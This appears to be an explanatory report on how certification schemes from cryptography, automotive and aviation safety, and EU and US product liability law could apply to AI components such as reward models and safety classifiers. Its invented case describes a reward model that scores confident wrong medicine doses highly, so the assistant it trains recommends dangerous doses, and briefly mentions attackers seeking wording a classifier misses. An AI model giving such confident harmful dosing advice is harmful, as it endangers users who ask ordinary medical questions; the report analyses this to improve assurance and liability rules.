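FIPS 140 is the American standard for *cryptographic modules*, the pieces of hardware or software that encrypt data and create keys. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use validated modules. An accredited private laboratory tests the module and reports to a programme run by the US standards agency NIST and its Canadian counterpart. The programme reviews the report and issues a certificate. A full certificate normally lasts five years.

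Many software makers license a validated module and build it into their products instead of validating their own. NIST advises buyers of such a product to ask for a signed letter that gives the module's certificate number and confirms that the module provides all the product's cryptography. That confirmation matters because a product could contain a validated module and still encrypt some of its data with other code. Similarly, an AI assistant's provider could truthfully advertise a certified classifier while using it to check only half of the assistant's replies.

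The certificate also lists the *operational environments*, the combinations of operating system and hardware on which the laboratory tested the module. Customers often want to run the module in other environments. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* lets a vendor or user move many software modules to compatible systems without changing the code, and affirm that they still work. The modules keep their validated status, but the programme "makes no statement as to the correct operation of the module" on the new system, or about the strength of the keys it generates there.

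A certifier could make nearly the same statement about version 2.1 and model B. The certificate would remain valid for the component, and whoever vouched for the new combination would be responsible for it. If the vendor wants more than that, a laboratory can run the full set of regression tests in the new environment. NIST then adds that environment to the certificate with the same assurance as the original ones.

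The weaker option is fairly safe for encryption because an encryption algorithm has one correct output for a given key and message on any processor, and anyone can compare a few outputs with published examples. But nobody can write down the correct outcome of training model B, so a seller who affirmed that version 2.1 would work with that model would be guessing.

Engineers can also judge which differences between two environments matter. NIST gives the example of two devices that differ only in storage. If their hard drives differ only in capacity, the laboratory only has to analyse the difference and confirm that both devices exist. If they have different types of flash memory, the laboratory repeats a small selection of tests. If one has a hard disk and the other a solid-state drive, the laboratory repeats the whole regression suite. No equivalent list exists for target models, and one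 would be hard to write, since even a reward model built from a close relative of the target can train the target badly, as Malik and colleagues found.

### Changes, patches and waiting times

The rules for changing a certified module are more detailed than anything yet proposed for AI components. The table simplifies some of them.

| Change | What the laboratory does | Effect on the certificate |
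|---|---|---|
| Another company sells the identical module under its own name | Confirms that the module is identical and that the original maker has agreed in writing | New certificate with the original expiry date |
| The vendor changes something unrelated to security | Verifies this and tests the requirements affected | Updated certificate, same expiry date |
| The vendor fixes a published vulnerability | Confirms that nothing else has changed, then runs a shorter set of tests | New version normally replaces the old one, same expiry date |
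| The vendor changes less than 30% of the security features | Runs the full regression suite against current guidance | New certificate and expiry date |
| The vendor changes more than that | Tests the module from the beginning | New certificate and expiry date |

The 30% limit applies separately to categories such as services and self-tests. A vendor that changed two of ten security services would be at 20%. Such a percentage would mean little for a reward model, since a small share of the ranked answers it was trained on could supply everything it learned about doses. The rule for resellers would transfer more easily. A company that put its own name on version 2.1 would get a certificate with the old expiry date, so it could not use the new name to make the tests look recent.

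Urgent fixes are a weak point of FIPS validation. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* explains that a module's validation covers the original version but not a patched one. Until the laboratory and the programme have processed the patch, a customer may have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired module that is not validated. The accelerated route for vulnerabilities shortens this period but does not eliminate it.

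Waiting times have been long. In a presentation on the programme, Lawlor (2025) estimated that a typical validation at the lowest security level takes about a year, of which testing takes only two to four months. An Intel module spent 341 days on NIST's list, including 250 waiting for a review to start, according to its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on the tracking site sec-certs. The site shows an Amazon module waiting for 301 of its 377 days on the list.

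In July 2026 FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, counted 285 cryptographic modules in review and 234 in laboratory testing. Certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 standard were due to lose their active status on 21 September. FedRAMP told cloud providers whose replacement modules were not ready that they could switch to a different approved module, keep the old one or adopt the new one early. The last two options required providers to record an open vulnerability.

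The queue has since shortened. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 24 November contained 182 modules, and eight of the 12 marked as pending review had reached that stage within the previous month. NIST has also issued two-year *interim* certificates after checking the reports only for completeness. This saves time by relying more on the laboratory. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues acknowledge that reviews have struggled to keep up with software releases, and describe tools for submitting test evidence in a standard, machine-readable form.

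New versions of a module can also wait a long time. Geomys maintains the cryptographic module for the Go programming language. Version 1.0.0 spent about 344 days on the list before Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) announced its certificate. By then the developers had released version 1.26.0, which had only just joined the list. sec-certs' dates suggest that the newer version was still there 198 days later. The list covers only full submissions and large updates, so it doesn't show how long small fixes take.

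Geomys lets programmers ask for the "certified" version or the one "in process", and updates what each label points to as certificates arrive. A catalogue of reward models could offer the same labels, but an integrator should also record the exact version it used, because the label could point to a different one by the next training run.

Delays like these would be a serious problem for reward models. NVIDIA released a successor to its March 2026 reward model after three months. If certification had taken as long as it did for Intel's module, the March model's certificate would have arrived about eight months after the successor.

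Keeping the certified part small can reduce the number of new certificates. A Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, changes every time a developer compiles it. Oracle's *FIPS 140-3 Kernel Module Implementation* (2026) describes how the company moved the cryptography into a separate certified module that could stay the same while the rest of the kernel changed. A classifier that reads plain text can stay separate from an assistant in the same way. An integrator can also keep a reward model's file separate, but the reward model still affects the weights of the model it trained.

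### ROCA, a flaw in a certified library

In October 2017 a group led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic revealed that a library from the German chip maker Infineon, used in certified security chips, had been producing weak keys for years. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec et al., 2017) explains how the attack known as ROCA exploits them.

An RSA public key contains a large number *N*, the product of two secret prime numbers *p* and *q*. Anyone who can recover *p* and *q* from *N* can work out the private key, and with properly chosen primes this is impractical. A smart card has a slow processor, so Infineon used a shortcut to find primes quickly. Its library looked only at numbers of the form

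$$p = k\cdot M + \big(65537^{a} \bmod M\big)$$

where *M* is the product of the first several dozen primes, or more for long keys. A number of this form is never divisible by any of those primes, so the search ends sooner. But *M* is nearly as large as *p*, which leaves few choices for *k*, and the powers of 65537 provide only a small fraction of the possible remainders. An attacker therefore has far fewer candidates to consider than with random primes.

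Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, estimate that breaking a 1024-bit key takes less than three months on a single processor core. A 2048-bit key would take about 141 years on one core, or around seven weeks on a thousand, which is expensive for an ordinary thief but affordable for a government or a large criminal group.

Other companies had built chips containing the library into login tokens and into the hardware that checks a computer as it starts up. The flaw had been present in certified devices since at least 2012, according to CRoCS's *ROCA*, a page from the group that found it. It also affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reported in mid-November that officials had found no evidence of identity theft.

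The affected devices held certificates under both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Under Common Criteria, the manufacturer writes a *security target* stating what the product should protect and against which threats. A laboratory then evaluates the product at one of seven assurance levels, which indicate how thorough the evaluation was, not how secure the product is. RSA's *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) notes that the smart card chip and its firmware had been certified at level 5+, a demanding level.

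Evaluators at that level study a chip's design and try to extract its secrets, for example by measuring how much power it uses. ROCA keys would also have passed many obvious checks, because their primes were real primes of the right length and the keys encrypted and decrypted correctly. Germany's cybersecurity agency, which certified Infineon's chips, routinely stated in its certificates that it had not rated the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. So a certificate could be accurate while buyers believed that it guaranteed strong keys.

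Common Criteria also lets the maker of a smart card build on the chip's evaluation without repeating it. This saves a great deal of work and is close to what a market in certified AI components would need. But any mistake in the first evaluation carries over into every later evaluation that relies on it. If ten integrators relied on the same report about version 2.1, all ten certificates would depend on a single evaluation of that version.

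Outsiders found the flaw by studying the keys that Infineon's chips produced, without access to the library's source code. A certifier of reward models could encourage similar work by requiring sellers to let independent researchers submit answers and see the scores. Researchers could then have discovered with little effort that version 2.1 favoured confident answers that gave the wrong dose.

### When a patch comes too late

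The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017. Entrust's *Impact of ROCA on SSL* (2017) reports that they agreed to wait eight months before making it public. Companies such as Microsoft, Google and Lenovo used the time to prepare updates. But correcting the library did not fix the keys it had already made, so their owners had to replace them. Estonia suspended the affected certificates in November 2017 and let cardholders renew them with a different kind of key.

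Most software flaws disappear once every copy has the patch. ROCA is closer to the problem with reward models, because a faulty tool had left lasting faults in the things it produced. It was still much easier to clean up. If *p* and *q* both have the special form, with exponents *a* and *b*, then

$$N = p\,q \equiv 65537^{\,a+b} \pmod{M}$$

and a random *N* would almost never satisfy this. Anyone could therefore check a public key in a moment, even if its owner had no idea which chip had produced it. No such test can reliably show from model B's answers that version 2.1 helped to train it, so somebody has to have kept a record.

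Repairs also cost more. A device can generate a new key in seconds or minutes, but a company has to pay to retrain a language model and then test it again. Suppose 40 companies had each trained three models with version 2.1. Checking 3,000 answers about medicines from each model would mean reading 360,000 answers, and some of the models might have no problem. If another company had trained a model on model B's answers, that model could repeat the dangerous doses even though the company had never used version 2.1.

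Classifiers are much closer to ordinary software in this respect, while for constitutions it depends on how they are used. A correction takes effect with the next conversation if the constitution is part of the assistant's instructions, but if the integrator used it in training, the model keeps what it learned from the old edition.

The eight months of silence would also be hard to justify for version 2.1. Secrecy protected the owners of ROCA keys because attackers did not yet know about the weakness. But a dangerous dose can harm someone who asks an ordinary question even if the flaw is secret, so the seller should tell integrators as soon as it has good evidence.

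## How do other industries certify a part before the whole is known?

An integrator wants to find out before release if a component doesn't suit its model. Suppliers of car and aircraft parts have a similar problem, because they often finish a part before anyone has designed the vehicle that will contain it. They usually solve it with a conditional certificate. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle, an assessor checks that the part is safe if those assumptions are true, and the vehicle's maker confirms that they are.

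For an AI component, the fitness claim would become

$$\text{for every } m \text{ and } s:\quad A(m,s)\ \Rightarrow\ T(c,m,s)\text{ meets }R$$

where *A* is the list of assumptions about the target model *m* and the settings *s*. As before, *T* is what results from using component *c* with them, and *R* is the standard it must meet. The seller doesn't have to name the target models, only describe them. But the integrator must be able to check everything in *A*, and *A* must include everything that matters.

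### Parts for a car that nobody has designed yet

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The approach is common, and the chip maker Renesas, for example, develops most of its safety products this way.

*Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), by the testing and certification company Intertek, divides the assumptions into two groups. Assumptions of use cover what the rest of the car does, such as how fast it responds and which safety mechanisms it has. Assumptions of environment cover things such as electrical characteristics and communication protocols. The supplier also writes a safety manual that explains how to install, configure and test the part.

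Suppose a supplier of brake controllers assumes the car will provide 9 to 16 volts, send a wheel-speed reading every 10 milliseconds, and have another way to stop if the controller shuts down. The carmaker can measure the voltage and timing, and check its own design for the backup brake. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* lists comparing the supplier's assumptions with the actual car as the first of four checks. The carmaker also confirms that the part's specification matches what the car needs, verifies that the software runs correctly on the car's hardware, and tests it with the rest of the system. The chip maker Microchip tells customers that the system builder must verify and fulfil all the assumptions.

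### Acceptance letters for aircraft software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a similar procedure in enough detail to follow step by step. Its guidance, *Reusable Software Components* (2004), covers software such as operating systems and communication protocols that one company writes and others build into aircraft equipment. The guidance is voluntary, and the FAA lists it as active. Before it came out, developers had no procedure for directly reusing evidence accepted for one company's project in another's.

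The evidence follows DO-178B, an industry standard that sets objectives for aircraft software. For each objective, the developer states how much *credit* it wants, what it assumes about the component's users, what evidence it has, and what work it leaves to the integrator. The developer can claim full credit only if the integrator has nothing left to do except show that the assumptions are true. Any other remaining work rules out full credit, even if the developer has specified it exactly.

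The developer, its first customer and the FAA agree on this plan early. The FAA then examines the component as part of a real project and issues an acceptance letter only after approving a product that contains it. The letter identifies the version, the assumptions, the known problems and the extra tests that the first customer ran. It also states that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other.

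A second company that wants to use the component starts from this letter. It must confirm the assumptions, complete the unfinished objectives, and measure timing and memory use on its own computer. It must also study the open problem reports and the component's record in service. The FAA doesn't need to review the developer's evidence again if the component is unchanged, the company stays within the letter's limits, and no new concern comes up.

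The developer's assumptions may turn out to be false. For example, the developer may have assumed that every user would keep the same compiler settings, which can change the processor instructions that the compiler produces from source code. A company that changes the settings loses credit for the objectives that relied on this assumption and has to supply the missing evidence itself. The letter is still valid for other companies.

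The letter doesn't cover a new version of the software. Whoever changes the component has to analyse what the change could affect. The FAA gives some numerical warning signs, such as spare memory below 5% or spare processing time below 10%. An integrator that makes changes without the developer's help becomes responsible for showing that the component meets the objectives.

After the sale, the developer must keep a list of every buyer, and integrators must report problems to both the developer and the authority that issued the letter. If the FAA orders a safety fix to any system containing the component, the component may lose its reusable status.

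The FAA also lets developers place source code in escrow instead of giving it to customers, if the agency can inspect it. A seller of reward models could protect its ranked answers the same way.

### The Ariane 5 failure

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the failure to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

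The rocket carried two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one in reserve. Their software aligned them before launch. On Ariane 4 the alignment function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the launch team could restart a late countdown without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

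The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds into the sequence the number became too large. The reserve unit shut down, and the active unit followed a fraction of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had never happened, and the rocket broke up under the force of the air.

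The engineers had analysed every operation that could cause this type of error, found seven variables at risk and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the variable that failed, this was true on Ariane 4's trajectory. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The decision to leave some variables unprotected was hard for outside reviewers to find among all the project's documents.

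The team had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use a software model of them instead, partly because the units were considered fully qualified on their own. The board accepted the technical arguments for this but saw "a definite risk" in relying on separate qualification or previous use. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the unit's software in a simulation with the actual trajectory.

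The board recommended that engineers make every restriction on a unit's use explicit, look for implicit assumptions in the code, and include trajectory data in specifications and tests. A conditional certificate that left out the limit on horizontal speed would not have saved the rocket.

### Safety components under the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It classes software as a *safety component* if the software performs a safety function in a machine or other product that the Regulation covers, and its maker markets it separately. To qualify, the software must also be something whose failure would endanger people, and the product must be able to run without it or with an ordinary part in its place.

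Makers of most products under the Regulation can assess their own compliance. But makers of safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" must involve a *notified body*, an independent assessor that a national government has approved. It can examine the design, approve the maker's quality system or check each unit. The same requirement applies to self-evolving safety systems that a manufacturer builds into its own machine.

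It is unclear which AI systems count as self-evolving, because the Regulation doesn't define the term (Intertek, 2025). A model whose weights never change after sale doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense, but Intertek interprets the term much more broadly than many technologists might expect. The European Commission is preparing a guide. In November 2026 it published four chapters, on subjects such as seat belts and vibration, but the drafting group had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

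The classifier in the invented case would fall outside the Regulation however the Commission interprets "self-evolving", because an online assistant that answers questions about medicines is not a machine. But if a warehouse used a language model to direct a robot arm, a separately sold classifier that blocked any command that would swing the arm towards a person would plausibly be a safety component. Giving it away would not exempt a company that supplied it as part of its business. A reward model used to train the language model probably wouldn't qualify, since it performs no safety function in the working machine.

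In July 2026 the EU stopped applying the AI Act's high-risk rules directly to machinery. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, and until then manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this leaves workers without clear protection. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

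The gap is smaller than they suggest, because the new deadline matches the date when the AI Act's high-risk rules for such products take effect. The Machinery Regulation also requires self-evolving control systems to record data about their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. But the records exist only so that authorities can check compliance, so they might not help a safety representative investigating an accident.

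The Regulation's rules for *partly completed machinery*, such as a robot arm without a tool, may suit sellers of reward models better. The maker meets the requirements that it can, signs a *declaration of incorporation* and supplies assembly instructions. The company that builds the finished machine is responsible for the requirements that only assembly can fulfil.

### Assumptions about a target model

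Engineers can list the conditions a brake controller depends on because they understand how voltage, temperature and timing affect it, but nobody understands training with a reward model well enough to write an equivalent list for one.

Even so, the seller of version 2.1 could state several useful assumptions. The table adapts the FAA's format to the invented case.

| Requirement | Credit | Seller's assumption | Work left for the integrator |
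|---|---|---|---|
| The seller had licences for the ranked answers | Full | The integrator uses the certified file | None, once the hash matches |
| The reward model usually scores the better answer higher | Partial | The target's answers resemble the test answers in language, length and subject | Measure accuracy on the target's own answers |
| Training stays within the tested range | Partial | PPO, normalised scores, λ of at least 0.1, at most 400 steps | Keep a training log and stop at the limits |
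| The trained model doesn't recommend dangerous doses | None | Nobody knows one that would be enough | Test the trained model |

The seller could also set limits on the target model's behavior before training. If the seller knows that version 2.1 overrates doses stated without a source, it could require that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the target's medical answers contain such a dose. The integrator could confirm this with 95% confidence by finding none in about 3,000 answers. Model B in the earlier example wrote such answers 5% of the time, so it would almost certainly have failed this check within the first hundred.

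This works only for flaws the seller knows about. On Ariane, engineers could search the code for every variable whose conversion might fail, and they found seven, but nobody can search a reward model's weights for every answer it scores too highly.

It is also unclear how to describe which target models a reward model can safely train. Shared lineage is not a reliable criterion, since reward models have failed with closely related models and worked with models from other families. Ariane 5's engineers knew its trajectory before launch but left it out of the specification. The nearest equivalent for model B is the series of answers it writes during training, which the integrator can't know in advance because it depends on the scores that version 2.1 gives along the way.

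The integrator could instead check model B during training, for example by asking it 300 questions about medicines every 50 steps and stopping if its answers differ too much from those the certifier examined. Someone would have to define what counts as too much. KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from its starting point but not in which direction, so it could be the same for a model that has drifted towards clearer explanations and one that has drifted towards overconfident advice about doses. No existing measure reliably shows when a model in training has begun giving answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

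An entry of "None" in the table is still useful. An integrator who saw it listed for dangerous doses would know that the certificate couldn't replace its own test. The FAA likewise accepts reusable components, though it warns integrators that such a component is unlikely to meet every objective.

A classifier that reads plain text is more like the brake controller. Its seller could assume that replies are in English and under 2,000 tokens, that every reply passes through the classifier, and that the integrator's software stops a flagged reply within a second. The integrator can test all of this before release. The seller would also have to assume that future messages will resemble those in the certifier's test, which is harder to confirm because users' interests change and attackers look for wording that the classifier misses. The integrator therefore has to keep sampling its messages for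 as long as it uses the classifier, whereas a carmaker can fix the supply voltage once, in the design.

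## Who is liable when a certified component fails in a new model?

A conditional certificate lists the checks that the integrator must still make, but it doesn't settle who pays if the finished product injures someone. Suppose the user in the invented case takes the dose that model B recommended and spends two weeks in hospital. The patient could sue the integrator, which offered model B to the public, or the seller of version 2.1, which most of model B's users won't have heard of. The certifier might also be a defendant, under different rules. European and American courts would handle the claim quite differently.

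### What the patient has to show in Europe

The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies if the integrator launches model B in the European Union after 8 December 2026. It replaces a law from 1985. Manufacturers must pay for injuries that their defective products cause, even if they took every reasonable care.

Software counts as a product under the directive. According to the recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain the articles), this includes AI systems, whether customers download them or use them online. Model B is therefore a product, and the integrator is its manufacturer. That would normally be true even if the integrator started from someone else's open model, because a company that substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's liability.

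A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Judges have to consider how the maker presents it, how people will foreseeably use it, and what other products they are likely to use with it. People foreseeably ask general assistants about medicines, so an assistant that confidently recommends a dangerous dose would probably count as defective. An integrator that printed "not medical advice" under every reply could still be liable, because the recitals state that liability "cannot be avoided simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

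The patient can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and the resulting financial losses. Companies can't claim under the directive, so an integrator that has to retrain model B would need to recover the cost through its contract with the seller.

### Is a reward model part of the model it trained?

The patient may want to sue the seller, perhaps because the integrator has gone bankrupt. Article 8 makes the maker of a defective component liable if the product's manufacturer built in or connected the component, or let someone else do so, and the component "caused that product to be defective".

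A classifier that checks model B's replies clearly fits this description, as does a reward model that picks the best of sixteen answers while the assistant is running. A reward model used only in training is harder to place because no part of it remains in model B. It is more like the mould used to make a bottle than the bottle's cap, so a court could decide that it isn't a component.

That might not protect the seller from liability. Version 2.1 is plausibly software, which would make it a product itself, and Article 8 also covers the maker of any defective product. The recitals support a broad reading because they extend liability to "any manufacturer involved in the production process" that supplied something defective. The patient would then have to prove that version 2.1 was itself unsafe and caused the injury. The rules are too new for any court to have decided this question.

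The seller may also benefit from the timing, because the 1985 law still covers products that reached the market before 9 December 2026. If the seller released version 2.1 in June 2026 and the integrator launched model B in 2027, the new rules would cover model B, but the claim against the seller might fall under the old law, which doesn't mention software.

A component maker has a defence if it can prove that the finished product's defect is "attributable to the design of that product" or to instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. Suppose the certificate required a drift penalty λ of at least 0.1 and the integrator used 0.02. The seller could argue that this choice made model B defective. To prove it, the seller would probably have to retrain model B several times with λ at 0.1 and show that the dangerous doses disappeared. If they didn't, the integrator's breach of the conditions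 did not cause the defect. Only component makers can use this defence, so it would be unavailable to a seller that had persuaded the court that version 2.1 was *not* a component.

The seller might instead plead that nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence is judged against the most advanced knowledge available at the time, not what this seller knew. It looks weak for version 2.1, because a pharmacist could have submitted some wrong doses and seen how highly the component scored them. It would be stronger for the kind of flaw that Fluri and colleagues describe, which barely affects the measured error. The defence also varies by country. The law firm Covington (2025) reports, in a survey updated in August 2026, that Germany and most other countries with published bills were keeping it, while Finland's draft left it out.

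### Splitting the cost

If the seller and the integrator are both liable, they are liable "jointly and severally", which means the patient can collect the full amount from either. Suppose the damages are €500,000 and a court holds the seller 40% responsible, but the seller can pay only €50,000. The integrator has to pay the remaining €450,000. If each company owed only its own share, the patient would receive €350,000.

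The company that pays can then try to recover the other's share. No contract can reduce what the patient may claim, but the two companies can agree who bears the final cost. Under the directive's special rule for small software suppliers, an integrator that has agreed by contract not to recover its losses from such a supplier can't do so after an accident.

EU rules define a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and either turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Halluminate, the seller of training environments, is under the staff limit, but its revenue and recent investment would probably make it too large. Covington notes that the German and Slovak drafts omitted the rule, and that Germany considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements. With or without the rule, an integrator that signs such an agreement is insuring the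 seller and should expect something in return, such as a lower price or the right to inspect the ranked answers.

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside a commercial activity, so if volunteers had given version 2.1 away, the patient could sue only the integrator. A company can still be liable for a product it gives away, because the recitals treat products supplied in a sponsorship campaign, for example, as commercial. NVIDIA gives away reward models and sells the chips that people use to train with them, so a claimant could argue that the free release is part of its business. NVIDIA could reply that, under the same recitals, putting open-source software in a public repository isn't commercial by itself.

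### Proof, and the weight of a certificate

A patient normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which would be close to impossible without access to version 2.1 or model B's training logs. Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. According to the recitals, this can include new documents that the defendant has to compile. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective.

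Courts also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, such as when a glass bottle explodes in ordinary use. In technically complex cases, a patient who would face excessive difficulty proving a defect or its effect need only show that the defect or effect is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of this complexity, and patients don't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

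A presumption of causation could matter more for reward models than for almost any other product. Proving that version 2.1, and not the prompts, the starting model or λ, caused the dangerous dose might take several expensive training runs. If the court presumes the link, the seller has to pay for those runs.

A certificate would not protect either company from the claim, because certification is not one of the defences listed in Article 11. The defence for products that are defective *because* they comply with the law would not apply, since no law required version 2.1 to reward confident answers. The certifier's test reports could still help to rebut a presumption. They would help the seller more than the integrator, because they concern version 2.1 and model A, while the patient used model B.

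The certificate would be more useful in the dispute between the two companies. According to the record for version 2.1, raters had not checked medical facts and only model A had been tested. An integrator that had read this would have little basis for claiming that the seller misled it. The record would be a weak defense against the patient's claim, because the patient never saw it, and it might help prove the defect.

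A broad certificate could also weaken an integrator's legal position, because the way a company presents a product affects how much safety people may expect from it. For example, an integrator would weaken its position if it advertised model B as "trained with a certified safe reward model" when the certificate covered only accuracy on ranked pairs.

Patients have three years to sue after they learn of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. The certificate for version 2.1 expires after 12 months, but the seller and the certifier would need to keep the evidence behind it for at least ten years.

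### Countries that missed the deadline

The EU Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven that had taken first steps and five with no visible progress. The Bundestag's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* reports that Germany's parliament voted on its law on 8 October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that the law applies from 9 December.

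Austria's public consultation on a draft law ended only on 12 November. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the government had still not put a bill before parliament. An Austrian patient injured in the meantime couldn't sue the integrator directly under the directive, because a directive binds governments, not private companies. Judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, and the patient might have a claim against the state for the delay.

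National laws can also differ in ways that affect AI cases. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger a presumption. It is unclear whether the directive allows this, since it generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

### Supplier agreements and the dispute over AI liability

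Article 25 of the AI Act requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. It deals with an earlier stage, when the integrator still needs information. The current wording, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, covers suppliers of models, tools, services and components. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

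An agreement for version 2.1 could give the integrator the labelling instructions, a list of known faults and the right to test the reward model on its own answers. Article 25 does not require the agreement to say who pays for an injury.

The exemption for free and open-source components doesn't extend to general-purpose AI models. NVIDIA built its generative reward models from Qwen3-235B, which is a general-purpose model. Training then specialised them in scoring answers, so it is debatable whether they are still general-purpose models.

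The larger limitation is that all of this applies only to high-risk systems. A general assistant that sometimes answers questions about medicines probably isn't one, so the two companies in the invented case probably had no duty to agree on anything. An integrator that marketed model B as a medical device for choosing doses could make it high-risk.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a further law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue for *negligence* under national law by making it easier to obtain evidence and to link a company's mistake to an AI system's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the European Parliament argued over whether to bring such rules back. Socialist and Green members were in favour.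 Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared a harmful AI system to a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

Van Sparrentak's charger is a slightly odd example, because the Product Liability Directive already treats AI software much like a charger. The patient would lose little from the withdrawal. People whose losses the directive excludes, such as victims of discrimination or businesses that lose money, would gain more from a new law. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that some members of the Parliament also worry about companies whose experiments harm outsiders. An AI system that is still being tested may not be on the market, so the directive may not apply to it. Kokalari's reply doesn't address any of these cases, because the AI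 Act regulates what companies do and doesn't give injured people a right to damages.

### Component makers in American law

American product liability is mostly state law, which judges have developed case by case. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law written by a private body of lawyers and judges, the American Law Institute. Under section 5, a component's seller is liable if the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. Even if the component is sound, the seller is liable if it *substantially participates* in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

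The supplier of a sound component generally isn't responsible for what others make with it. DuPont sold Teflon to a company that used it in jaw implants, which broke down inside patients. Several courts refused to hold DuPont liable because Teflon was a safe material with many uses and the other company had designed the implants.

The seller built version 2.1 to train assistants, and it rewards confident wrong doses whoever uses it, so it isn't much like Teflon. The patient could therefore argue that it is defective in itself. Under the Restatement, that argument would usually require a *reasonable alternative design*, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the danger. An obvious candidate would be having pharmacists check the ranked answers about medicines.

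If the court found version 2.1 sound, the patient would need to show substantial participation by the seller. Merely answering technical questions probably wouldn't make the seller liable, but having its engineers choose model B's prompts and λ might. This discourages sellers from helping integrators use a reward model properly, because doing so carries more legal risk than sending the file with a list of warnings.

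### Recent rulings on AI as a product

All of this applies only if the court accepts that software is a product. The most prominent ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had been using the chatbot app Character.AI, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app".

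The ruling also covers component makers. The mother sued Google, alleging that it had contributed technology to the app's design and supplied the computing the app depended on. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI chatbot a product* reports that the judge found these allegations enough for a claim that Google had substantially participated. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied creating "any component part" of the app.

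At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish what Google had done. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that the judge refused to let the defendants appeal early. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case ended without a trial or an appeal.

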